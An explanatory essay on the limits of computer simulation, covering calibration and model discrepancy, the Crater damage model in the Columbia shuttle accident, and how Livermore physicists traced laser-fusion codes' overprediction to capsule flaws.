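# Physical tests and the limits of simulation: when plans need feedback from the real world

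## What a simulation needs from experiment

A simulation is a computation that steps a mathematical model of a physical system forward to predict what the system will do. Engineers use simulations to try out a wing or a robot's movement before anybody builds it, and materials scientists use them to study compounds that nobody has yet made. The main attraction is lower cost. In vehicle safety work, a single data point can require crashing a prototype, as the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) notes. Shaw, Luckring and colleagues (2023) report that aerospace analysts are now asked to cut physical testing while still ensuring that their designs perform reliably and safely. Machine learning adds to the appeal of simulation. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes neural networks that imitate slow quantum calculations almost as accurately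 and run orders of magnitude faster. But a network that imitates a calculation also reproduces its errors, and researchers need physical measurements to find out how well the calculation matches the real world.

### The parts of a simulation

A ball falling from a tower is about the simplest thing to simulate. The simulation needs an equation for the ball's motion, in which downward speed grows at a constant rate. It needs a value for that rate, which is the acceleration due to gravity, g. Quantities like g, which appear in the equations but whose values must come from elsewhere, are called parameters. The simulation also needs starting conditions, which are the ball's height and speed at release. (In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is worthless, which is a separate limit on prediction.) Finally, it needs a numerical method, because a computer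 cannot follow continuous motion. The usual method divides time into short steps and updates the ball's speed and height at each one.

Large engineering codes have the same parts, but more of them. A model of how earthquake waves cross a region needs the stiffness and density of the rock at every point, so it can have thousands or millions of parameters.

### Checking and fitting

Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Suppose a cyclist writes a program that predicts travel time by dividing distance by an assumed speed. She can verify it without riding by entering 30 km at 15 km/h and checking that it returns two hours. For the falling ball, algebra gives the exact answer: without air, a 5 m drop takes 1.010 seconds. The crudest stepping method gives 1.060 seconds with steps of a tenth of a second, and 1.015 with steps of a hundredth. Most real problems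 have no exact answer to compare with, so analysts shrink the steps and check whether the result approaches a stable value. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify codes with high confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck.

Validation means comparing a model's results with measurements to check that its equations describe the real system well enough for a stated use. Our cyclist does this by timing her ride. A three-minute error in the predicted time may not matter if she has ten minutes to spare before a train, but it matters a great deal in a race. The choice of quantity matters as much as the acceptable error, because a model may predict the average stress in a machine part accurately but the maximum stress, where cracks start, much less accurately. Engineers have formal procedures for this comparison, with error bars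 on both the computed and the measured value.

Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain parameters until its output matches measurements. For example, a cyclist whose rides keep taking longer than predicted lowers the assumed speed from 18 to 15 km/h, and the predicted times then match the actual ones.

The validated range is the set of conditions (sizes, speeds, temperatures, materials) in which somebody has compared the model with experiment. The cyclist has tested her program only on flat roads in dry weather, so she knows little about how well it would work on a mountain pass. The edge of the range can be hard to draw. The National Research Council considers a model tested on a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball, and asks whether its range includes a softball. The softball lies between the other three in size and density, but it differs in surface smoothness, which affects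 drag and which the model ignores. When a problem has dozens of such dimensions, almost any new case falls outside the region that the tests enclose.

A surrogate, which statisticians usually call an emulator, is a fast statistical model, often a neural network, trained to imitate a slow simulation. For example, after enough queries the cyclist notices that her program always returns about four minutes per kilometre, and uses that rule instead. A surrogate trained only on a simulation's output also copies the simulation's errors, so it saves computing time but adds no evidence about the physical system.

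### Wrong parameter or missing physics?

Calibration looks like a way of learning from experiment, and it is one, but it has a weakness that matters for nearly every use of simulation. The standard way to write the problem down comes from two statisticians, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*:

measurement = simulation(conditions, parameters) + model discrepancy + measurement error

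The conditions are what the experimenter can set or read off, such as the height of a drop. The model discrepancy is the error that remains even with the best parameter values, because the model leaves something out or gets it wrong. Measurement error comes from the instrument and the person using it, such as a stopwatch and the person timing the drop. The original version also allows for a constant that rescales the simulation's output. Before this paper, modelers commonly tuned the parameters until the output fitted the data, then predicted with the tuned values. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead estimated the discrepancy together with the parameters and carried the uncertainty in both through to the prediction. They tried their method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

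The measurements carry information only about the sum of the simulation's output and its discrepancy from reality, as Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*. A change in the discrepancy can therefore cancel out a change in a parameter and leave the fit exactly as good.

The falling ball makes this concrete. Take a ball with a terminal speed of 30 m/s, meaning that at 30 m/s air drag balances its weight and it stops accelerating. True gravity is 9.81 m/s². The drag grows with the square of the speed, so after a fall of height h the ball's speed v follows

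v² = 30² × (1 − e^(−2gh/30²))

Now suppose the modeller has left out air drag. Her model is v² = 2gh, and she treats g as a parameter to fit. She drops the ball from 5 m and measures 9.64 m/s at the ground. With g at 9.81 m/s², her model gives 9.90 m/s, which is slightly too fast, so she lowers g to 9.29 m/s² to match the measurement. She then uses the calibrated model to predict the ball's speed after a drop from 100 m.

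| Drop height | True speed at the ground | Calibrated model without drag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6.2 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 5 m | 9.6 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 13.3 m/s | 13.6 m/s |
| 20 m | 17.8 m/s | 19.3 m/s |
| 50 m | 24.4 m/s | 30.5 m/s |
| 100 m | 28.3 m/s | 43.1 m/s |

The model predicts 43.1 m/s, which is more than 50% above the true speed of 28.3 m/s. The 5 m data showed no sign of this error. More drops between 2 and 6 m would hardly have helped, because the model's error in that range is at most about 0.1 m/s, which an ordinary speed measurement could miss. A single drop from 20 m would have revealed the problem.

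In the relation above, the 5 m measurement fits equally well with g = 9.29 and no discrepancy, g = 9.81 and a discrepancy of −0.26 m/s, or g = 9.00 and a discrepancy of +0.15 m/s. Looking up the correct value of gravity would not help, because the model would still lack a drag term. At 100 m it would predict 44.3 m/s, which is a little less accurate than the prediction with g = 9.29.

More data does not fix an estimate that is wrong because the model leaves something out. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) illustrates this with a simple machine that turns effort into work at a true rate of 0.65 but loses a growing share of the output to friction as effort rises. The model ignores friction and fits a straight line. With 11 measurements at moderate effort, the fitted rate is 0.533 with an uncertainty of 0.023. With 91 measurements, it is 0.528 with an uncertainty of 0.007. The extra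 data barely changes the estimate but triples its claimed precision, so the true value is now about seventeen uncertainties away.

Adding a flexible discrepancy term, as Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed, partly fixes the problem. The study behind this example, *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014), used such a term. The stated uncertainty about the rate became much wider and more realistic, though the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions inside the range of the data were good and improved with more measurements. Outside that range, more measurements did not help because they carry no information about the discrepancy there. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) still describes the framework as widely considered a gold standard for prediction between data points, but with serious drawbacks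 for anyone who wants the true parameters.

Telling a wrong parameter from a missing effect takes information beyond the existing data, and more varied experiments can provide it. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs or several operating conditions, since the two errors rarely affect all the measurements in the same way. The 20 m drop serves this purpose for the ball. Varied experiments cost money, though, and engineers often have to manage without them. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, makes two practical compromises: it calibrates only the parameters that matter most, and it leaves the discrepancy out of the calibration and models the remaining error afterwards. This can give a usable correction for the printer at hand,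 but it doesn't ensure that the fitted parameters are correct.

A correction to a model can be trusted further from the data when it is based on physical knowledge of the missing effect. The National Research Council compares two corrections to a gravity-only model that had failed for a basketball and a baseball. The first adds an amount to the computed fall time that is proportional to the drop height and larger for less dense balls. It fits the measured drops well, but a ball in this model never reaches a terminal speed, so the predictions become inaccurate at some greater height that can't be determined from the data. The second adds a drag term to the equation of motion. This term also has a parameter to fit, but it makes a falling ball approach a terminal speed, so the council trusts this model further from the data.

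The newest statistical work makes the same trade in more abstract form. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, note that nobody can recover the true parameter without constraints on the discrepancy, and that existing methods largely fail to predict beyond the data. Their method avoids this by requiring the discrepancy, at the true parameter values, to have a known average, zero by default, over chosen regions. They applied it to the mirrors in the lithography machines that print computer chips, and it accurately predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the fitted data. This impressive result depends on the assumption about the average. For the falling ball, the default would be false because drag always slows the ball down, and imposing a zero average around 5 m would give 9.29 again.

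### Four reasons for physical tests

**Unmeasured parameters.** Theory often supplies the form of an equation but not the values of its parameters. In the council's drag model, the friction coefficient could at first have been anywhere between 0.2 and 2.0, and it took twelve timed drops of three kinds of ball to narrow that range. This reason for testing goes away once someone has measured a parameter well and the value carries over to the new case. That is true of gravity in real life, but less so of the friction coefficient, which changes with the ball's speed and surface.

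*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) separates the errors that a modeller can estimate by experimenting on the simulation from those that she cannot. She can rerun the program with a finer grid, or let a supposedly constant parameter vary, and see how much the answer shifts. Such reruns cannot reveal the size of an effect that is missing from the program because it was too complicated to include or because nobody knew about it. She can make an informed guess about an effect she knows of, but an unknown one turns up only when a measurement disagrees with the prediction.

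**Equations that take too much computation to solve fully.** Sometimes physicists know the equations but lack the computing power to solve them exactly. The Schrödinger equation in principle describes all systems of electrons and atomic nuclei, but Smidt points out that physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen and already need approximations for helium. For molecules and crystals, they use a range of faster methods, each of which gives up some accuracy for speed. A slower, more accurate calculation can check a faster one, so computing replaces some measurements here, and faster machines and better algorithms should let it replace more. Where the more accurate calculation would take too much computation, researchers need experiments to measure how far off the faster one is.

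A simulation usually takes its shapes and materials from the drawings, but the manufactured object is slightly different, with a weld that did not take or an alloy from a poor batch. The National Research Council shows why this difference needs separate treatment with the example of a weapon that has a 10 percent chance of failure. If the cause is a manufacturing process that spoils one unit in ten, most of the stockpile works. If the cause is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either every unit works or none does. The chance of failure for a single weapon is the same in both cases. A flawless simulation of the design would remove the doubt about the science, but only inspecting or testing actual hardware can find the spoiled units.

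Better computing addresses some of these reasons for experiment more than others. More computing power helps directly with solving equations, and good records of past measurements can supply many parameters. Neither solves the problems of unknown physics and faulty units.

### Can anyone prove a model right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. They had in mind models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those meant to support a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

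They define verifying a statement as establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every element is fixed in advance. Models of nature are open systems because their inputs are only partly known. Hydrologists, for example, measure the properties of rock on a small scale and then assign values to blocks that may be kilometres across. Models also rest on side assumptions, such as that minerals and water have reached equilibrium, so when a prediction fails, it is often unclear whether the main idea or a side assumption is to blame. A successful prediction is in one way harder to interpret, because a different model might also have matched the data, or two errors may have cancelled out. In the 5 m drop, gravity set too low made up for the missing drag. Concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the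 consequent, like inferring from a wet street that it must have rained. A match can confirm a model to some degree, but never completely.

Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked the predictions of calibrated groundwater models against what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, usually because it was based on a wrong picture of the system or because conditions had changed in ways the modellers did not foresee. The review shows that models of real systems can match past data well and still forecast poorly. Five models are too few, and groundwater is too hard a case, to give a failure rate for simulation in general.

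The usual reply to the claim that models cannot be validated is that a model only has to be fit for its purpose, not true. Rykiel (1996) surveyed ecology and found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. The National Research Council gives the most careful version of the reply. It concedes that simply calling a model "validated" cannot be justified, and asks that any such claim specify the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the conditions covered. It also warns that demanding proof before using a model can keep people from acting when they should.

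Researchers working on Yucca Mountain had already proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the rules are adequate and who decides what error is acceptable.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on how the model is used. Forecasters in Norman, Oklahoma, can compare each day's predicted high temperature with the thermometer. In the council's data, the National Weather Service forecast came within 6°F of the actual high 90 percent of the time, while a forecast that repeated today's temperature came within 14°F equally often. People can rely on that figure for tomorrow without proving the weather model true. The designers of a waste repository have no such record, and they must predict conditions that no one can measure before the decision to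 build.

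## The shuttle Columbia: a damage model used outside its test data

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off from Florida on 16 January 2003 with a crew of seven. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA staff saw the strike the next day when they reviewed the launch film, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers spent the following week trying to calculate the damage, and they concluded that Columbia could return safely. On 1 February it broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and everyone on board died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam had broken through the front edge of the wing. During re-entry, superheated air flowed through the breach and melted the aluminium structure inside.

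### What Crater was built to predict

Light, fragile tiles protected most of the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. To estimate how deeply the foam might have cut into them, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used an equation called Crater. Engineers had written the original version in 1966, during the Apollo program, for impacts by tiny meteoroids, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth p of the hole:

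p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and V is the part of its velocity directed straight into the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from test results rather than theory.

Those tests fired small projectiles, of at most 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), at single tiles. Nobody tested larger ones because engineers did not believe that debris that large could hit the shuttle. Crater was normally used on launch day to judge whether ice falling from the tank was a threat. Boeing's analysts estimated that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches, which would give it 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The board later settled on an estimate of 1,200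 cubic inches (about 20 litres), or 400 times the volume of that projectile.

| Quantity | Limit of the tests or equation | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 lb per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 ft/s | about 700 ft/s |

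The foam's speed, density and proportions were within Crater's validated range, but its size was far outside it. The equation returns a number for any size. For the same speed, foam and tile, it predicts a hole about six times as deep for a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across as for one 3 inches long and 1 inch across. No test had used anything that large, so nobody knew whether this scaling held.

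### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted a hole more than three inches deep in places where the tile was less than two inches thick, according to a Los Angeles Times report from that February, *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. Taken literally, the prediction meant that the foam could have exposed the aluminium skin.

The engineers had two reasons to expect less damage than Crater predicted. In the tests with small projectiles, it had predicted deeper holes than those that formed, so they considered it conservative. They also knew that the bottom layer of each tile is denser and much stronger than the rest, which the equation ignores. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, the Boeing slides of 23 January by Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), states that the dense layer would survive a foam strike even in the worst case.

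A model's record of overestimating damage within its validated range is good evidence that it will overestimate the damage from the next small projectile. That record applies to a much larger projectile only if the cause of the overestimates works the same way at that size. An error can change direction outside the tested range, as it did in the falling-ball model without air drag, whose prediction was slightly too low at 2 m and much too high at 100 m. Someone who had checked that model only at 2 m would have raised its prediction for 100 m, making its error larger.

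There is also a physical reason to doubt that Crater's tendency to overestimate damage would carry over to larger pieces of foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003) presents a separate model of foam hitting tile, which Southwest Research Institute built for the investigation. In earlier tests, foam projectiles with very small cross-sections had done less damage than this model predicted, probably because they buckled before pressing on the tile with full force. If buckling also explains some of Crater's overestimates, Crater would have a smaller safety margin for a block of foam six inches thick.

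The argument about the dense layer was better, because the layer had a real effect that the equation left out. But the engineers had no test or calculation showing that the layer would stop something so large. Given what they knew in January, I think the only conclusion they could defend from Crater's output was that the depth of the damage was unknown. There was little evidence even that Crater was conservative for small projectiles. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford risk analyst who had led a 1990 study of tile damage, told the Los Angeles Times that Boeing had drawn this conclusion from very few samples.

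### The leading edge

The front edge of each wing is made of 22 curved panels instead of tiles. The panels are about a quarter of an inch thick and made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a brittle composite that withstands higher temperatures than the tiles. Crater did not apply to RCC, so the analysts used a similar equation that engineers had fitted in 1984 to tests with ice. Those tests used ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, and were meant to determine how thick the panels needed to be. The Boeing slides state that no data existed for foam hitting RCC.

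The ice equation indicated that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. A separate analysis found that the foam could have hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did any further analysis of the panels.

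The foam's mass and contact area mattered more than its density. An ice cylinder of that size weighs about 34 grams, while the board put the foam at 1.67 pounds (760 grams), about 22 times as much. Southwest calculated that a large block of foam presses on a panel with only about 48 pounds per square inch, but over some 190 square inches, for a total load of more than 9,000 pounds. This load bends the whole panel until it cracks. A small piece of ice cannot load a panel in this way, however dense it is.

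### What managers did with the analysis

The engineers did not consider their calculation good enough and wanted photographs of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, which might have let them observe the damage instead of extrapolating. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such images. On 22 January NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take them, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. The chair of the mission management team had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for images, but not the engineers analysing the strike. According to notes the board obtained, she said that nothing could be done even if the images showed damage.

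The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the images. They couldn't do this without evidence of serious damage, and they needed the images to find out how serious the damage was.

On 24 January they briefed the manager of the engineering support room. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on debris hundreds of times larger than the debris in its database. An hour later he summarised their work aloud to the mission management team, without their charts. He mentioned uncertainty about the debris's size, location and angle, but not that they had used the model so far outside its test data. Nobody asked a technical question, and the team treated the strike as a matter of replacing tiles after landing.

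Managers were less worried because foam had hit shuttles on many past flights, sometimes in large pieces, without destroying one. That record was some evidence about tiles, but it gave no reason to think that a leading-edge panel would survive a direct hit from a large piece.

The model's failure was separate from the failures of management. Better managers could not have made Crater accurate for a 20-litre block of foam, and no other approved tool was ready. But they could have ordered the photographs, which did not depend on Crater. The engineers share some of the blame because they told managers that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. The board also faulted the analysis for not giving a range of uncertainty, and managers for not demanding one.

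### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, many at NASA still doubted that foam could break an RCC panel. The board and NASA had Southwest Research Institute test this at full scale. The institute fitted a 35-foot rectangular barrel to a nitrogen-powered gun previously used to study bird strikes on aircraft. For the panel tests, it fired blocks of the same type of foam, measuring 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches and weighing 1.67 pounds.

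The first targets were tiles on a landing gear door. In five shots at 717 to 827 ft/s and shallow angles of 5 to 13 degrees, the foam left small gouges three times and no damage twice. Southwest's model explains this result. Its staff had crushed small cubes of foam and tile to measure their strength, and calculated that foam starts to crush a tile when its speed perpendicular to the surface reaches 224 ft/s. By my calculation, that speed did not exceed about 180 ft/s in any of the five shots. The threshold does not depend on the size of the foam, and it also fitted earlier tests with one-inch pieces. However, the large shots were all below the threshold, so they did not test whether crushing starts above it. The gouges also began at the edges of tiles, which the model of a single tile did not cover.

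The engineers were probably right that the tiles would suffer less damage than Crater predicted, but their argument was weak and they were lucky. Being right about the tiles made no difference to the crew, because the foam had hit the wing's leading edge.

Investigators had few RCC panels to spare, and they could fire at each one only once because hidden cracks from the first shot might affect the result of a second. They therefore practised on fibreglass panels from Enterprise, a shuttle that never flew in space. The first shot at real RCC was on 6 June 2003, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal. The foam hit panel 6 from the shuttle Discovery at 768 ft/s and made a 5.5-inch crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage.

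On 7 July the team fired foam at panel 8, the most likely site of the real strike. This panel had flown 26 missions on the shuttle Atlantis. The foam hit it at 777 ft/s (237 m/s) and an angle of about 25 degrees, and punched a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 cm). Warwick reports that even the testers were surprised. The foam weighed the same as in the June test and was only slightly faster. But the team had rotated the gun barrel so that a long edge of the block landed squarely on the panel, so the foam pressed on a much larger area.

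The test showed that foam could open a hole of this size, though it could not reproduce the exact damage to Columbia. The investigators had to estimate the point of impact and chose an aim point that would load the panel heavily, although Southwest's calculations gave higher stresses for a hit three inches to one side. The evidence that the real breach was in panel 8 came from recovered debris, sensor data and analysis of the heating.

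### A model built from measured materials

The board concluded that Crater was inadequate and recommended that NASA develop and validate physics-based models of debris damage. The main model used LS-DYNA, a general program for simulating crashes and impacts. It divides the foam and the panel into thousands of small elements, then calculates in very short time steps how each element pushes on its neighbours, deforms and breaks. The foam's size is part of the model's geometry, so the program has no constant fitted to small projectiles, but it does need data on how each material behaves.

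Programs of this kind existed in January 2003, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for debris analysis because comparing their results with tests would have taken too long. A more detailed simulation would therefore not have helped the engineers much that week unless someone had already done those tests.

*Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*, by Fasanella, Lyle and colleagues, describes how a team from NASA, Boeing and the US Army supplied the missing data. Foam responds differently when compressed quickly, so the team tested it in a 14-foot drop tower, using bungee cords to speed up the falling weight. In the simulation, they gave the RCC the average properties of newly made material and set it to fail when stretched by about 0.6%, but real panels vary widely and lose some strength with each flight.

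They then compared the simulation with the July test. The simulation produced a hole of about the right size and broken pieces of similar shape. Just before the panel broke, the largest deflection was about 1.2 inches in both, and the calculated strains roughly followed the readings from five gauges near the impact. Agreement across several different measurements is much stronger evidence than a match in hole size alone, because errors are less likely to cancel out in all of them. But the comparison was made after the test. The models that Boeing ran beforehand had no rule for when the RCC would fail, so they could calculate stresses but could not predict the hole.

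The simulations were most useful for exploring cases that would have used up too many panels to test physically. Southwest's model of panel 6, for example, showed that a lower point of impact and a spinning block of foam could together raise the peak stress in the panel's rib by 61%. Before it could fly again, NASA needed far more cases to decide how large a piece of debris the shuttle could tolerate at each speed and location. *A Summary of the Space Shuttle Columbia Tragedy*, by Melis, Carney and colleagues, reports plans for hundreds of LS-DYNA runs. If a run predicted unsafe damage, engineers would have to redesign the source of the debris to shed smaller pieces. The team was also measuring the properties of ice, other foams and heat-resistant coatings, and firing more projectiles at RCC, before relying on LS-DYNA for those kinds of debris.

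## Laser fusion: from a failed prediction to a forecast corrected by experiments

Crater was a single equation, and Boeing's analysts had about a week to apply it. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, have far better tools for planning fusion experiments. They began writing a laser-fusion code, Lasnex, in 1970 and a second one, HYDRA, in 1994, according to the laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025). HYDRA runs on some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But between 2009 and 2012, the codes predicted large amounts of fusion energy that never appeared. The physicists spent the next ten years finding out why real implosions did worse than simulated ones. In late 2022, the laboratory took those reasons into account in its forecast for a new design, which it gave about an even chance of success. The design succeeded.

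### Imploding a capsule of hydrogen

Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser with 192 beams, which all reach one target within a few trillionths of a second of each other. The target is a metal cylinder, or hohlraum, about 11 mm long and 6 mm across, with a hole at each end for the beams. The cylinder holds a round capsule about 2 mm in diameter, with a shell made of plastic or, in more recent experiments, diamond. Frozen deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, line the shell, and the same mixture fills the centre as a gas.

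Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes what happens in a shot. The beams heat the hohlraum to more than 3 million °C, and its walls give off X-rays. The X-rays blast material off the capsule's surface, which pushes the rest of the capsule inward, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The capsule squeezes the gas inside it into a hot spot, where deuterium and tritium nuclei fuse and release neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei). If the alpha particles heat the surrounding colder fuel enough, it fuses too and the burn spreads. Livermore counts a shot as ignition if the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target. This definition leaves out the roughly 300 megajoules (MJ) that the laser draws from the power grid for each shot.

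Small flaws can ruin a shot. A bump on the shell grows as the shell shrinks, and shell material that mixes into the hot spot cools it. Cooler fuel produces fewer alpha particles to heat it, which reduces fusion further. A slight error in the simulated shape of the hot spot can therefore make the predicted energy wrong by a factor of ten.

The accuracy of these codes also matters for nuclear weapons. The United States stopped exploding them in 1992, and it relies on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Weapons scientists check their codes against data from the old underground tests and against laboratory experiments, and one of NIF's main purposes is to recreate some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion for these checks. NIF also tests materials directly. In October 2025 staff exposed plutonium from an old weapon core and a newly made one to the neutrons from a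 3.6 MJ shot, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports. A bad prediction for a 2 mm capsule shows how far off a code can be when nobody has tested it under the conditions in question, and nobody can now run that test on a complete warhead. The bad prediction does not show that the codes are wrong about warheads.

### The campaign that missed

The National Ignition Campaign, NIF's first attempt at ignition, ended in September 2012. Its best shots produced about 9 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, while unambiguous ignition would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁶, more than fifty times as many.

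That July, David Crandall, an adviser at the US Department of Energy, summarised the views of a panel of outside experts in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012). He highly praised the laser, the targets and the measuring instruments. But state-of-the-art codes had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least that alpha particles would heat the fuel substantially, and neither had happened. The reviewers concluded that the codes were "of limited utility in choosing the next set of experiments", and called this the most important problem to solve.

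Several parts of the simulation were wrong. The codes could not predict how strongly the X-rays would push on the capsule, so the physicists multiplied the computed X-ray flux by a correction factor that changed during the shot and reached 60%. Better data on how the shell material behaves under pressure later reduced the correction to about 20%. Shell material also mixed into the fuel sooner than predicted. Yields dropped sharply once the shell moved faster than about 300 km/s, but the design required 370 km/s.

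The correction factor was a form of calibration, and it had the same weakness as the falling-ball model without air drag, in which a wrong value of gravity hid a missing force. With the X-ray drive adjusted, the simulations reproduced the speed of the shell, the moment of peak fusion and the mass of shell left over. They also came close on fuel temperature, density and the size of the hot spot. Yet *Progress in modeling ignition implosion experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark, Eder and colleagues, 2013) reports that they predicted on average ten times too many neutrons. Agreement on several measurements was good evidence for the simulation of the foam that hit Columbia's wing panel, but it was weaker evidence here, partly because the physicists had tuned the drive to match the shell's motion and partly because the neutron yield depends on details of the hot spot that the other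 measurements hardly reflect.

The reviewers thought ignition before the end of 2012 highly unlikely. Some wondered whether NIF had enough energy to ignite a capsule at all, while others expected success within a few years. For its last months, the campaign planned to use thicker shells and more laser power without first finding out why the codes were wrong. The reviewers accepted this plan for the time left but wanted a broader program of physics experiments if it failed.

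### Finding the missing flaws

Some of the most useful experiments that followed were designed to photograph the capsules as they imploded, rather than to produce fusion energy. Physicists lit the capsules from behind with X-rays from germanium, and the images showed that the shells were more lopsided than physicists had assumed in their simulations. The images also showed a clear scar across the capsule left by the "tent", a plastic membrane that holds the capsule in the middle of the hohlraum.

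The tent is only tens of nanometres thick. Some scientists had worried about it before NIF opened, but in 2007 computers could not simulate it in enough detail, and cruder estimates suggested that its effect would be barely visible in such images. To check that the tent was responsible, the team photographed capsules held by membranes 110, 45 and 15 nanometres thick. Thinner membranes reduced the scar only a little. The scar vanished when the team mounted a capsule on a stalk instead, which identified the tent as the cause without relying on simulations.

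Physicists then repeated the simulation of one of the campaign's best shots, fired on 21 March 2012, with the newly discovered flaws included. The number of dimensions in such a simulation determines which flaws it can contain. A one-dimensional run treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, in which everything depends only on the distance from the centre. Two-dimensional runs allow flaws that are symmetrical around an axis, such as a ring-shaped scar. Three-dimensional runs allow flaws of any shape, but they need a lot of computing time, about 10 million processor-hours in one case.

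The one-dimensional simulation predicted 125 times the measured yield, according to *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015). The best two-dimensional simulations published before the new flaws were discovered predicted 15 times the measured yield, and a three-dimensional simulation that included those flaws predicted 1.5 times the measured yield.

In an earlier analysis of the same shot, Clark and colleagues showed where the reduction came from by starting with a perfect sphere and adding one flaw after another.

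| Simulation of the March 2012 shot | Neutrons (× 10¹⁴) | Ratio to measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sphere, one dimension | 313 | 75 |
| Uneven X-rays added, two dimensions | 88.6 | 21 |
| Tent added | 55.0 | 13 |
| Tube for filling the capsule added | 28.0 | 6.7 |
| Surface roughness added | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| Shell material mixed into the hot spot | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Uneven ice layer added | 9.5 | 2.3 |
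| Full simulation in three dimensions | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Measured | 4.2 | 1 |

The measured 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons correspond to about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than a thousandth of what the laser delivered.

Clark's group repeated the work in 2016 and found ratios of about 79 in one dimension, 2.6 in two and 1.4 in three. A page from that paper appears in the slides *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023). Across the three analyses, the ratios differ most for the perfect sphere (75, 125 and 79) and are fairly close for the full simulation (1.8, 1.5 and 1.4).

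They also differ on how much damage the tent did. It looks minor in the table, where it was added after the uneven X-rays. The 2016 paper instead added each flaw separately to a perfect capsule. The tent was then the worst flaw in this shot, cutting the yield fifteenfold, compared with eightfold for uneven X-rays and fivefold for surface roughness. In a 2013 shot with a differently shaped laser pulse, uneven X-rays did the most harm.

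The physicists reduced the error from a factor of 125 to 1.5, but they already knew the experiment's result and had set some of the inputs from measurements of the flaws. The 2013 simulations represented the tent with an artificial dent, adjusted until the simulated scar resembled the one in the X-ray images, rather than calculating its effect from the physics of a thin membrane. The physicists also set the amount of shell material in the hot spot by hand, at 200 billionths of a gram, although X-ray measurements of this shot suggested about 400, give or take 140. Adding this material brought the computed yield closer to the measured one, but worsened the match for two other results that had been close. The computed fuel temperature fell well below the measured value, and the computed compression rose well above its measured value. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that bumps on the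 real shell grew faster than in the simulation. They also pointed out that they had analysed only one of about two dozen ignition experiments.

Designers got better evidence for the diagnosis by acting on it. By 2014 HYDRA could simulate the tent properly, and they changed the tent so that it held the capsule at its poles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that capsules then performed better, as predicted. A model is less likely to be right by accident when it correctly predicts the effect of a change than when it has only been fitted to old shots.

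### Measuring what goes wrong

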